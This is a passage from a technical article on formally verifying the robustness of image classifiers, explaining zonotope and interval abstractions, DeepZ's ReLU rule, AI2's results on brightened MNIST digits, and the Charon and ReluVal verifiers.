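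The second defect can matter more than the size of the shape. Goubault and Putot consider a program that takes x between −1 and 1 and returns y = x + 1 if x is at least 0 and y = x − 1 otherwise. One zonotope encloses the result with y = e₁ + e′, where e₁ is the noise symbol of the input. Subtracting the input leaves e′, which correctly places y − x in [−1, 1]. A strictly smaller zonotope also encloses the possible pairs (x, y), but it uses only new symbols. Subtracting the original input from its form for y gives [−3, 3], because the two share no symbols that could cancel.

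### Max pooling

Max pooling also becomes a case distinction. A window of four values has four cases, one for each position the largest value may have. Each case requires the value in that position to be at least as large as each of the other three. The operation within a case is affine, since it copies that value and drops the others. AI2 first reorders the values so that each window's entries are next to each other. It then goes through the windows one at a time. For each case, it takes the meet with that case's conditions and applies the copying map, and then it joins the results.

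Suppose a window contained only p₂ and p₃. If p₂ ≥ p₃, then e₂ lies in [−1/3, 1] and the maximum is p₂, which lies in [0.9, 1]. Otherwise the maximum is p₃, which also lies in [0.9, 1]. The two forms share no noise symbol, so their join is 0.95 + 0.05·e″, where e″ is a new symbol. The interval [0.9, 1] is exact, but the join loses the relation between the maximum and the two pixels. If a later neuron subtracts p₃ from this maximum, the analysis gives [−0.1, 0.1], while the true difference lies in [0, 0.1].

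### Several zonotopes at once

The simplest way to avoid the losses of a join is to keep the parts separate. In a powerset domain, an enclosure is a set of shapes, and it contains every point that lies in at least one of them. Joining two enclosures puts their shapes in one set, which adds no points.

Every unstable ReLU may split each shape in two, so the number of shapes can quickly become too large to handle. Gehr and colleagues therefore use a bounded powerset domain, which holds at most N shapes. Whenever there are more than N, AI2 replaces the two shapes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres with their join, and repeats this until at most N remain. For example, if N is two and three intervals are centred at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, AI2 would merge the first two.

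A heuristic chooses which shapes to merge. A bad choice can make the result looser, but it cannot make the analysis unsound, because a join always encloses both of its parts. Larger values of N bring the analysis closer to examining every piece of the network, but require more computation.

### Checking the enclosed scores

At the end of the analysis, AI2 has an enclosure of all possible scores and must show that the expected label scores highest everywhere in it. For each of the nine other digits, it takes the meet of the enclosure with the condition that this digit scores at least as high as the expected one. If all nine results are empty, the proof is complete. The meet may add points but never removes one that satisfies the condition, so an empty result means that no point in the enclosure satisfies it. In a powerset domain, this check must succeed for every shape in the set.

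In the example, the box for the hidden values has a in [0.75, 1] and h in [0, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic gives

A ∈ [0.75, 1]
B ∈ [0.8 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 0, 0.8 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.1] = [0.6, 0.85]

The intervals overlap. The guaranteed margin is 0.75 − 0.85 = −0.10, and the proof fails.

Part of the overlap comes from an impossible combination of values. B reaches 0.85 only if a = 1 and h = 0.1, but a = 1 requires both pixels to be white, and then h = 0. The true range of B is [0.6, 0.8], which still overlaps with [0.75, 1]. Tighter intervals for the separate scores therefore can't prove the property, and a proof has to bound the difference between the scores.

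Boxes can do this too if the verifier subtracts earlier. The last layer and the subtraction are both affine, so the verifier can combine them into one affine map and compute 0.2a − 0.5h directly from the hidden values. The smallest value of this expression over the box is 0.2 · 0.75 − 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.10, so the proof succeeds. The bound is still 0.03 below the true minimum because the box allows a = 0.75 together with h = 0.1, which no brightened image can produce. Getting a = 0.75 requires both pixels to keep their original values, while h = 0.1 requires p₂ to be white.

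For zonotopes, the subtraction of affine forms achieves the same without any rearrangement. With the joined form h = 0.1·e′, the margin is

0.2a − 0.5h = 0.175 + 0.015·e₂ + 0.01·e₃ − 0.05·e′

Its minimum is 0.175 − 0.075 = 0.10, no better than the folded box's, because the join removed every symbol that h shared with a.

With two zonotopes and no join, the negative part has h = 0 and a margin of at least 0.15. On the non-negative part, the margin is

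0.1875 − 0.0225·e₂ + 0.035·e₃

which is smallest at e₂ = 1 and e₃ = −1, where it is 0.13. That point corresponds to the real image with p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0.9, so the bound is exact.

### ReLU in one piece

DeepZ, a later tool, reaches the same bound with a single zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) present it in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, where they criticise AI2's ReLU rule as slow and imprecise because it relies on a general-purpose join. DeepZ avoids splitting the zonotope by replacing each unstable ReLU with a sloping band that contains the ReLU's graph.

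Let z be the input to the ReLU, with lowest value l < 0 and highest value u > 0. The output of the rule is

λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

where e_new is a new noise symbol. For a given z, the output can lie anywhere between the lines λz and λz + 2μ.

This is sound because the ReLU never falls below the lower line or rises above the upper one. The lower line's slope λ lies between 0 and 1, so λz is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph on this interval. Since the graph bends upwards, it never rises above that line.

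Other slopes would also be sound with a suitable offset. Singh and colleagues choose the one that minimises the area of the band between z = l and z = u. If λ is smaller than u/(u − l), the upper line must pass through (u, u), and the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. If λ is larger, the upper line must pass through (l, 0), and the area is λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows with λ. The area is therefore smallest at λ = u/(u − l).

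For h, we have l = −0.15 and u = 0.1. This gives λ = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 and μ = 0.015/0.5 = 0.03. The band has an area of 0.015. A horizontal band with λ = 0, which uses the same interval for h as a box, would have an area of 0.025. The rule returns

h = 0.4·(−0.025 + 0.075·e₂ − 0.05·e₃) + 0.03 + 0.03·e₄
 = 0.02 + 0.03·e₂ − 0.02·e₃ + 0.03·e₄

Unlike the joined form, this one still contains the symbols of both pixels. The two parts of the margin are

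0.2a = 0.175 + 0.015·e₂ + 0.01·e₃
0.5h = 0.01 + 0.015·e₂ − 0.01·e₃ + 0.015·e₄

Subtracting the second from the first gives

0.2a − 0.5h = 0.165 + 0.02·e₃ − 0.015·e₄

The symbol e₂ has cancelled because brightening p₂ raises both a and the enclosed h, and with these weights the two effects on the margin are equal and opposite. The effects of e₃ add up, since brightening p₃ raises a and lowers h. The smallest possible value is 0.165 − 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.13, which is the true minimum. Symbols rarely cancel completely in a trained network, but partial cancellation also tightens the bound.

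DeepZ's bound is exact here because the margin is smallest at z = u, where the upper line touches the ReLU. How the methods compare depends on the weight of h in score B. The following table gives the guaranteed margin for three versions of B. A positive margin means the proof succeeds.

| Method | B = 0.8a + 0.5h | B = 0.8a + 1.6h | B = 0.8a − 0.5h |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
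| Boxes, scores compared separately | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Boxes, difference folded into last layer | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| One zonotope, split and joined | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Two zonotopes, no join | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| One zonotope, DeepZ rule | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

In the second version, folding no longer lets boxes prove the property, but DeepZ's rule still proves it. In the third version, boxes give the best bound. A larger h helps label A, so the bound depends on the lower limit of h. The box has the correct limit of 0, while DeepZ's form for h allows values down to −0.06. Albarghouthi calls the two ways of enclosing a ReLU incomparable because the parallelogram has the smaller area but contains negative outputs that the box excludes.

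Polyhedra do not have this problem. The smallest convex shape around the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle defined by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ λz + 2μ. Its upper edge is the same line as in DeepZ, so a polyhedron would not improve the bound in the first two versions. In the third, the condition h ≥ 0 gives the exact value of 0.15. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses an intermediate approach, constrained zonotopes, which add linear conditions on the noise symbols to exclude outputs that a ReLU cannot produce.

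*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) notes that there is in general no single best sound transformer, because different rules balance precision against computation in different ways. DeepZ's rule needs little computation. It changes only the form of the neuron it is applied to, so a program can process all the neurons of a layer in parallel, and the work per neuron grows in proportion to the number of noise symbols. Singh and colleagues also considered minimising the volume of the entire zonotope instead of the area of each band, but found that this needed too much computation. They give similar rules for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth activation functions that AI2 does not support.

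*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still uses this kind of rule, handling stable ReLUs exactly and adding a noise symbol for each unstable one. The 8 with 84 eligible pixels starts with at most 84 symbols, so a network with 500 unstable ReLUs would raise the total to at most 584. Albarghouthi mentions that some tools limit the computation by removing symbols along the way, which makes the enclosure larger.

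The number of unstable ReLUs also largely determines how tight the final bound is. If there are none, the network is a single affine map on the whole region, and the zonotope gives the exact minimum of the margin. Each unstable ReLU adds its own error, which later layers can magnify. A larger δ allows more pixels to be brightened, which widens the intervals inside the network and tends to make more ReLUs unstable. Proofs therefore become harder as δ grows, even for images on which the network is robust.

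## What AI2 proved about brightened digits

A verifier that never proved anything would still be sound, so Gehr and colleagues tested AI2's usefulness by counting how many brightening properties it could prove on networks of different sizes and timing the proofs. Later verifiers have gone well beyond this 2018 experiment, but researchers still refer to it. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) cites it as an example of classical abstract interpretation, but mentions only the fully brightened image, not the whole region the proofs cover.

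### Ten digits and eight networks

Gehr and colleagues selected ten MNIST images and combined each with six values of δ (0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085), which gives 60 properties per network. A property holds if the network gives every image in S(x, δ) the same label it gives x, even if that label is wrong.

The 60 tests are not independent, because a network that is robust on a digit at one bound is also robust on it at every smaller bound. The true answers for a network are therefore determined by the largest of the six bounds at which it is robust on each of the ten digits.

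Seven of the eight MNIST networks are fully connected, with three to nine layers of 20 to 200 neurons. The largest, written 9×200, has nine layers of 200 neurons, or 1,800 in total. The eighth network follows LeNet, an early convolutional design. It has two blocks, each with two convolutional layers followed by a max pooling layer, and then three fully connected layers. Its layer sizes imply about 12,400 ReLUs. The figure of 53,000 neurons that Gehr and colleagues give for convolutional networks in their main findings fits their larger network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, rather than the MNIST one.

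Every network classified at least 90% of the test images correctly. At exactly 90% accuracy, ten random test images would have a 65% chance of including at least one misclassified digit. Some of the proofs may therefore show that brightening doesn't change a network's wrong answer.

### Boxes and zonotopes on the convolutional network

On the convolutional network, AI2 proved no properties with boxes at δ = 0.025 or above. With zonotopes, it proved the property for eight of the ten digits at both 0.025 and 0.045, and for at least one digit at 0.085. No run on this network took longer than 1.5 minutes.

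Boxes prove less because they discard the relations between neurons, but they need far fewer computing resources. According to the notebook *Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, an interval analysis takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary run of the network, while zonotopes can need hundreds of times more memory.

Gehr and colleagues note that the number of proofs falls towards zero as δ grows, which they attribute to larger regions being more likely to contain adversarial examples. That is probably part of the reason, but larger regions also loosen AI2's enclosures. The results for the convolutional network cannot separate these two causes, because AI2 does not produce counterexamples and Gehr and colleagues report no other search for them on this network. At δ = 0.025, for example, the network could be robust on eight, nine or all ten of the digits.

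The 80% figure also cannot serve as an estimate for the MNIST test set. Even if the ten images were a random sample, eight successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the true rate. Gehr and colleagues do not explain how they chose the images, so even this wide interval may not apply. Later experiments used larger samples. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, for example, drew 1,000 MNIST images at random for the darkening version of the test. An 80% success rate in a sample of that size would narrow the interval to about 77% to 82%.

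The choice of images can also affect how the methods compare. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, boxes and zonotopes proved the same properties at 0.065 and 0.085, the two bounds where boxes should do worst. This may be because some photographs contain no nearly white values. The brightening region of such a photograph is a single image at every bound, which any method can handle.

### The largest fully connected network

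On the 9×200 network, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes, all at the two smallest bounds. With a single zonotope, it proved 43, including all 20 at those two bounds and at least half at each larger bound. With up to 64 zonotopes, it proved 45.

Some of these proofs are probably trivial. If the pixels are stored grey levels divided by 255, the region at δ = 0.001 contains only the original image, as the conversion to grey levels showed. Gehr and colleagues do not state how they scaled the pixels, so this scaling is an inference. Their definition of the region assumes values up to 1, and *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rescaling the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1 as the usual preparation. Dividing by 256 would lead to the same conclusion, because the brightest possible pixel would be 0.996, below the threshold of 0.999, and no pixel could change. The inference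 would fail if Gehr and colleagues had resized or smoothed the images, since this could create values between the grey levels.

When a region contains one image, every interval has width zero, so a box analysis amounts to an ordinary run of the network. Boxes should therefore prove all ten properties at δ = 0.001. The other one of their 11 proofs must be at δ = 0.005, where the regions of some digits also contain a single image.

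The following table shows the counts for the two largest fully connected networks, before and after removing the ten properties at δ = 0.001. Reluplex is a complete solver that Gehr and colleagues ran for comparison. The last column assumes 8-bit pixels.

| Network | Method | Proved, out of 60 | Proved without δ = 0.001, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×200 | Boxes | 11 | 1 |
| 9×200 | One zonotope | 43 | 33 |
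| 9×200 | Up to 64 zonotopes | 45 | 35 |
| 9×200 | Reluplex, one-hour limit | 0 | 0 |
| 6×200 | Up to 64 zonotopes | 57 | 47 |
| 6×200 | Reluplex, one-hour limit | 3 | 0 to 3 |

The correction strengthens the case for zonotopes, because it removes nearly all the properties that AI2 could prove with boxes. It also lowers the success rate of a single zonotope on the 9×200 network from 72% to 66%. At the four bounds from 0.025 upwards, where pixels can rise by more than one grey level, AI2 proved 23 of 40 properties with a single zonotope.

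### The comparison with Reluplex

Reluplex was a strong competitor at the time. *Reluplex* (2017) reports a test of eight simple queries about networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight, while the best of the five general-purpose solvers answered three.

To check a robustness property, Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It describes the network by linear equations and ReLU constraints, and adds the condition that some other label scores at least as high as the expected one. It starts from an assignment of values that may break some of these constraints and repairs it step by step, fixing values outside their permitted range before ReLUs whose output does not match their input. If the same ReLU needs repair five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, with that ReLU active in one and inactive in the other. An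 assignment that satisfies every constraint is a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, none exists and the property holds.

True properties tend to take longer to check than false ones because a proof has to rule out every case. In the aircraft tests, splitting about 10% of a network's 300 ReLUs, or about 30, often settled all the others. The same share of the 9×200 network would be about 180 splits, and the number of cases can double with each one.

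Gehr and colleagues ran Reluplex and AI2 on all seven fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per property. On networks with at most 600 neurons, Reluplex usually finished within a few minutes, and the two tools proved roughly the same properties. Because Reluplex is complete, this is the experiment's best evidence that AI2's enclosures are precise. Reluplex crashed on some properties, which weakens this evidence somewhat and, according to Gehr and colleagues, explains why AI2 proved slightly more on the smaller networks.

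On larger networks, Reluplex often ran out of time. It proved 3 of the 60 properties on the 6×200 network, while AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57. Reluplex proved none on the 9×200 network, but refuted some with counterexamples. AI2 needed less than ten seconds per property on average with a single zonotope, and at most a few minutes with 64.

The time limit accounts for part of this gap. On one of the aircraft properties, Reluplex needed an average of about 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks on which it found a proof, and those networks have only five inputs. A one-hour limit would have stopped many such proofs. Gehr and colleagues therefore ran Reluplex without a limit on properties of the large networks that AI2 had already proved, and it often took more than 24 hours. Their average running times count timeouts and crashes as finished runs, so they understate how slow Reluplex was on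 the large networks.

Reluplex proved none of the ten properties at δ = 0.001 on the 9×200 network, which fits poorly with the idea that these properties are trivial. Reluplex starts with no upper limits on the values inside the network and derives them only during the search, so it may not recognise that fixed pixels determine those values. It may also have crashed on these properties, since Gehr and colleagues do not list its failures by bound. The result therefore does not refute the inference about 8-bit pixels, but it is a reason not to treat that inference as established.

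The comparison leaves out the convolutional network because Reluplex did not support convolutional layers. Xu and colleagues later applied Reluplex to only the fully connected part of such a network. They varied the values that this part receives from the convolutional layers, then tried to reconstruct an image that would produce the altered values. For one handwritten 6, Reluplex found no misclassification when each value could change by 0.2, but at 0.3 it found values that the network classified as a 5. This result does not certify any brightening region, because the changes were to intermediate values.

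### Why 64 zonotopes added so little

Allowing 64 zonotopes instead of one raised the number of properties AI2 proved on the 9×200 network only from 43 to 45. Gehr and colleagues also write that AI2 proved more properties with 64 zonotopes than with one at each of the four bounds from 0.025 upwards. That would take at least four more proofs, for a total of 47 or more, so the two statements cannot both be right, and the exact gain is uncertain. Gehr and colleagues do not explain why it was not larger, but the way AI2 works suggests several reasons.

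Keeping shapes separate can certainly help. Anderson and colleagues give an example with two inputs p and q, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(p − 3q + 1)
h₂ = ReLU(3q + 1)
A = h₁ + 1.1h₂ − 3
B = −h₁ + h₂ + 1.2

Label B always has the higher score, because its margin, 4.2 − 2h₁ − 0.1h₂, has a minimum of 0.1, at p = 1 and q = 0. The proof fails after the join because the single zonotope contains a point where both scores are 1.2, but it succeeds if the two zonotopes are kept separate.

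This network has only one unstable ReLU, since the input to h₂ is never negative. With more than six unstable ReLUs, 64 zonotopes may be too few to keep all the pieces separate. The 9×200 network has 1,800 ReLUs. If just 20 were unstable, there could be about a million pieces, and AI2 would have to join most of them. AI2 joins the shapes with the closest centres, but the distance between centres may have little to do with how much a join loosens the bound on the margin.

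The joins are also imprecise. The DeepZ rule of Singh and colleagues avoids them and needs only one zonotope in this example. The unstable ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 1.1 − p + 2.7q. Its smallest value, 0.1, is the margin's exact minimum.

Finally, Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the properties on the 9×200 network. If both tools worked correctly, these false properties must be among the 15 that AI2 could not prove with 64 zonotopes. Gehr and colleagues do not say how many there were, but if there were even two, no verifier could have proved more than 58 of the 60 properties.

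Other properties that AI2 failed to prove may well be true. Later results for another region suggest how many proofs a loose enclosure can miss. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) tested networks of the same 9×200 shape on L∞ balls of radius 0.015, which let every pixel move up or down by almost four grey levels. DeepZ proved 12% of the correctly classified images robust. The paper's new verifier, RefineZono, proved 38%, averaging about 14 minutes per image. It uses an optimisation solver to tighten the ranges of the inputs to selected ReLUs, which narrows the bands that enclose these ReLUs or shows that they are stable. At least 26% of the correctly classified images were therefore robust even though DeepZ could not prove it.

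## Combining proof with a search for counterexamples

When AI2 fails to prove a brightening property, either the network is not robust or the enclosure is too loose, and AI2 gives the same answer in both cases. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) call the second case a false alarm in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Charon, a tool that Anderson and colleagues presented in 2019, looks for a counterexample before each attempt at a proof. If it finds neither a counterexample nor a proof, it splits the region in two and tries again on each part.

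### Search, prove, split

Charon takes a network, a region and an expected label, and follows three steps:

1. It searches the region for the image with the smallest margin, using projected gradient descent. If the margin it finds is zero or negative, that image is a counterexample and Charon stops.
2. Otherwise, it chooses an abstract domain and tries to prove that the margin is positive on the whole region, as AI2 would. If the proof succeeds, the region is finished.
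3. If the proof fails, Charon picks one pixel and a brightness value, cuts the region in two at that value, and starts again from step 1 on each part.

The two parts together cover the region, so proving the property on both parts proves it for the whole region. A counterexample in either part refutes the property.

The two-pixel classifier used earlier to compare enclosures illustrates the procedure. Its hidden values are a = ReLU(p₂ + p₃ − 1) and h = ReLU(p₂ − p₃), with p₂ in [0.85, 1] and p₃ in [0.9, 1]. In the version with scores A = a and B = 0.8a + 1.6h, the margin A − B is 0.2a − 1.6h. Its true minimum is 0.02, at p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0.9, but boxes only guarantee that it is at least −0.01.

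Suppose the search starts at the original image, (0.85, 0.9). As long as p₂ is below p₃, h is 0 and the margin falls only if a pixel gets darker, but no pixel in the region can be darker than in the original. The search therefore stays at the original image, where the margin is 0.15, and finds no counterexample. The box proof also fails, so Charon has to split the region. If it splits p₂ at 0.925, the box bound becomes 0.11 on the darker half and 0.005 on the brighter half. Both bounds are positive, which proves the property.

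If the second score is changed to B = 0.8a + 2h, the classifier is not robust, because the margin at (1, 0.9) is −0.02. A search from the original image still gets stuck at 0.15 and misses this counterexample. The darkest image in the brighter half is (0.925, 0.9), where p₂ is already above p₃. A search from there raises p₂ to 1 and finds the counterexample.

| Part of the region | Lowest margin found, B = 0.8a + 1.6h | Box bound | Lowest margin found, B = 0.8a + 2h | Box bound |
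|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| p₂ from 0.85 to 0.925 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| p₂ from 0.925 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | −0.02 | not needed |

Splitting can thus help the attack as well as the proof, but the choice of pixel matters. If Charon had cut p₃ at 0.95 in the first version, the box bound on the darker half would still have been −0.01, so Charon would have had to split again.

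### Why smaller regions are easier, and what they cost

In a smaller region, the images are more alike, so the impossible combinations of values that a box allows loosen the bounds less. ReluVal, an earlier verifier, relied on this. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, explain it with a small network that computes (2x + 3y) − (x + y), for x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The bracketed sums lie in [11, 27] and [5, 11], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 22] for the difference. This is too wide to prove that the result is at most 20, as required. Splitting the range of y at 3 gives [2, 16] for one half and [6, 20] for the other. Their combined range, [2, 20], is just tight enough for the proof, though still wider than the true range of [6, 16].

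Wang and colleagues also prove that repeated splitting can bring the output interval as close to the true range as desired. If each input range is cut into N equal pieces, the output interval is wider than the true range by at most 2L·w/N, where w is the width of the input ranges and L is a constant that depends on the network.

The problem is that splitting the range of each of d inputs into N pieces produces N^d regions. For the 8 with 84 eligible pixels, cutting every pixel's range once would produce 2^84 regions. An L∞ ball would produce far more, because it lets all 784 pixels vary.

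Charon does not normally need all these pieces, because it stops cutting a part once it has a proof for that part. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a network computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, each between 0.3 and 0.7, and two cuts are enough. Boxes suffice to prove the smallest of the three pieces, and zonotopes prove the other two. With dozens of pixels, though, a single cut may change very little. If 84 pixels have equally wide ranges, halving one range reduces the region's diameter (the largest distance between two of its images) by less than half a percent.

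Wang, Pei and colleagues, who created ReluVal, write in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) that splitting inputs becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. Their next verifier, Neurify, splits on the sign of a ReLU's input instead, as many current verifiers do. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that splitting inputs still has one advantage, because narrower inputs can tighten the ranges in every layer, whereas splitting a ReLU may not help in the layers before it. It also finds input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs.

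The number of proofs needed when splitting a region depends on how many quantities can vary independently, which may be fewer than the number of pixels. For uniform brightness shifts, the images form a line, and Neurify halves all the pixel ranges at once. Cutting the line into 1,000 pieces therefore takes 1,000 proofs, however many pixels the image has. The brightening region S(x, δ) can't be split this way because its pixels vary independently.

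### A policy learned on aircraft networks

Charon has to choose a domain for each proof and a place for each cut. Anderson and colleagues leave both choices to a learned policy. It looks at four numbers:

- the distance from the centre of the region to the lowest-margin image that the search found
- the margin of that image
- the size of the network's gradient there
- the average width of the region along its inputs

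A search that finds no counterexample is still useful. For example, if the smallest margin it found is close to zero, the proof will probably need a more precise abstract domain.

The policy multiplies these numbers by a matrix of parameters and turns the results into decisions. For the proof, it selects either boxes or zonotopes and sets the maximum number of shapes. For the cut, it selects one of two pixels, the one with the widest range or the one with the most influence on the score of the expected label. It then places the cut between the centre of the region and the image the search found. Every cut is a threshold on a single pixel, because a slanted cut could leave parts that are no longer boxes or zonotopes.

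Anderson and colleagues chose the parameters by Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning settings that take a lot of computation to test. It builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the parameters, uses it to pick promising values, tests them, and updates the model. They scored the parameters on 12 robustness properties of a network for aircraft collision avoidance. The penalty for a solved property was the number of seconds Charon needed, and the penalty for a property still unsolved after 700 seconds was 1,400. This favours policies that solve hard problems slowly over faster policies that leave more problems unsolved.

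The policy was trained on only twelve properties of an aircraft network with five inputs, whereas an MNIST classifier has 784. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the small number of features kept the policy from overfitting. None of the four features is tied to a particular input, so the same policy can run on a network of any size. A bad policy would waste time but could not produce a false proof, because every proof still comes from a sound analysis of parts that cover the region.

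Anderson and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of successive decisions, as a future improvement. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses it to choose which ReLU to split.

### Stopping with a near-counterexample

The procedure described so far might never end, for example if the margin reaches zero at exactly one image in the region. No sound verifier can prove robustness on any part that contains this image, and gradient descent may keep approaching the image without ever reaching it. A search that always found the true minimum would ensure that the procedure ends, but Anderson and colleagues note that such a search could decide robustness by itself.

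The modified procedure instead relaxes the stopping test and stops when it finds an image whose margin is at most η, a small positive tolerance. The paper calls this tolerance δ, which is unrelated to the brightening bound. Such an image is a near-counterexample, which the network may still label correctly.

With this change, Anderson and colleagues prove that Charon always stops, either with a proof or with a near-counterexample. They assume that each cut leaves parts with at most λ times the diameter of the region being cut, for a fixed λ < 1, and that the diameter of the output enclosure is less than K times that of the region, for some constant K. If the original region has diameter D, the enclosure after k successive cuts has a diameter below K · λ^k · D, which eventually drops below η/2.

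At that point, one of the two tests must succeed. Suppose η = 0.1 and the search returns an image with a score of 7.00 for the expected label and 6.89 for the runner-up. The margin is 0.11, so the image is not a near-counterexample. But the enclosure contains this image's scores and has a diameter below 0.05. The expected label therefore scores above 6.95 and every other label below 6.94 throughout the enclosure, so the proof succeeds.

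The first assumption is harder to meet than Anderson and colleagues suggest. Avoiding cuts at the edge of the region, which they write is enough, does not guarantee it. If one pixel's range is already very narrow, cutting it again hardly changes the diameter, so no fixed λ works for all such cuts. Always halving the widest range would satisfy the assumption, but Charon's policy may cut the most influential pixel's range instead.

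Even when the guarantee applies, Charon may take unreasonably long to finish, so in practice it still needs a time limit. With 84 equally wide ranges, halving the diameter takes 84 successive cuts along each branch, and the number of branches can double with every cut.

The tolerance affects only refutations, so a proof still covers every image in the region. A near-counterexample may itself be a false alarm. Running the network once on that image would show whether it is.

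### The brightening benchmark

Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 brightening problems, using six fully connected networks (three for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10) and one convolutional network. Each problem had a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time, summed over all threads, so Charon gained no advantage from running in parallel. The paper mentions about 100 properties per network, but its totals leave only 17 for the convolutional one.

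Neither the paper nor Anderson's 2023 dissertation, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, which repeats the experiment, gives the thresholds τ. It is therefore unclear how the problems compare with those of Gehr and colleagues, who used six bounds, or whether some of the regions contain only the original image.

The comparison with ReluVal and Reluplex leaves out the convolutional network, which neither tool supports. "Solved" means proved or refuted.

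| Other tool | Problems | Problems Charon solved, relative to the other tool | Counterexamples the other tool found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2, one zonotope | 602 | 84.7% more | none, as it does not search |
| AI2, up to 64 zonotopes | 602 | 59.7% more | none, as it does not search |
| ReluVal | 585 | 2.6 times as many | 0 |
| Reluplex | 585 | 16.6 times as many | 1 |

Charon found counterexamples for 123 of the 585 problems on fully connected networks. These count as solved, although AI2 could not have solved them. Charon solved at most 602 problems in total, so at least a fifth of its successes were counterexamples. Counting only proofs, its lead is at most 47% over AI2 with one zonotope and 27% over AI2 with 64. This is still a clear improvement, but much of the reported lead comes from Charon's search for counterexamples.

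On problems that both tools solved, Charon was about six times as fast as AI2 with 64 zonotopes, but only 1.12 times as fast as AI2 with one zonotope. AI2 with 64 zonotopes ran out of time on every problem for the convolutional network.

Anderson and colleagues had no access to the original AI2, so they wrote their own version. They followed the published transformers exactly and used the same library for the shapes as Charon does. This makes the comparison fairer, because neither method benefits from a faster library. But the running times and timeouts for AI2 come from this new version, and the original might have done better or worse.

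Of the tools compared, ReluVal is the most similar to Charon because it also alternates between enclosing and splitting. Charon solved every problem that ReluVal solved, and many more. Among the properties that hold, ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% as many as Charon. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to Charon's learned policy, but the tools also use different enclosures. ReluVal tracks a lower and an upper formula for each neuron in terms of the inputs, and switches to plain numbers when a ReLU is unstable. Anderson and colleagues could not run ReluVal's splitting rule inside Charon because their library does not support these enclosures. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of learning from that of the enclosures.

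Anderson and colleagues describe ReluVal as having no counterexample search, but by default it tests the midpoint of each part it creates. The midpoint of a brightening region is the image with every eligible pixel halfway to white. These tests found no counterexamples, while gradient descent, which reduces the margin step by step, found 123 on the same problems.

### How many failed proofs were real failures

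The 123 refuted properties make up 21% of the problems on fully connected networks. If the counterexamples are genuine, no sound verifier could have proved more than the other 79%, however tight its enclosures. Some of AI2's failures on the benchmark therefore occurred because the networks violated the properties.

Two omissions make the figure less certain. Anderson and colleagues do not give the tolerance η they used, so some of the 123 images could be near-counterexamples that the network labels correctly. They also do not say whether the expected label was the correct one or the one the network gives the original image. If it was the correct one, any image that the network already misclassifies counts as refuted without any change to its pixels. This could matter a good deal for the CIFAR-10 photographs, which fully connected networks often misclassify, but the paper does not break the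 123 down by dataset.

For digits, the counterexamples that Reluplex found on the 9×200 network of Gehr and colleagues are firmer evidence, though no count is given. The properties tested there require the network to keep the label it gave the original image, so a misclassified original cannot explain the counterexamples. Slightly whitening nearly white pixels must have changed the network's answer.

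## A darkening test under the same name

Some later papers that cite Gehr and colleagues use the name "brightening attack" for a perturbation that makes pixels darker. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, by Tran, Bak and colleagues, introduced this perturbation in 2020, and *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, by Zhang and Xu, adopted a slightly different version in March 2025. Neither version shares any images with the region that AI2 certifies, so a percentage for one test provides no information about the other.

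### From nearly white to nearly black

Tran, Bak and colleagues work with grey levels from 0 to 255 and choose a threshold d. Every pixel with x_i ≥ d must take a new value between 0 and δ·x_i, and all other pixels stay the same:

D(x, d, δ) = { x′ : for every pixel i, 0 ≤ x′_i ≤ δ·x_i if x_i ≥ d, and x′_i = x_i otherwise }

Zhang and Xu replace the upper limit δ·x_i with 255·δ. The table below gives the values a pixel of grey level 250 may take under each definition, assuming d is at most 250.

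| Definition | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gehr and colleagues | 250 only | 250 to 255 |
| Tran, Bak and colleagues | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 12.5 |
| Zhang and Xu | 0 to 2.55 | 0 to 12.75 |

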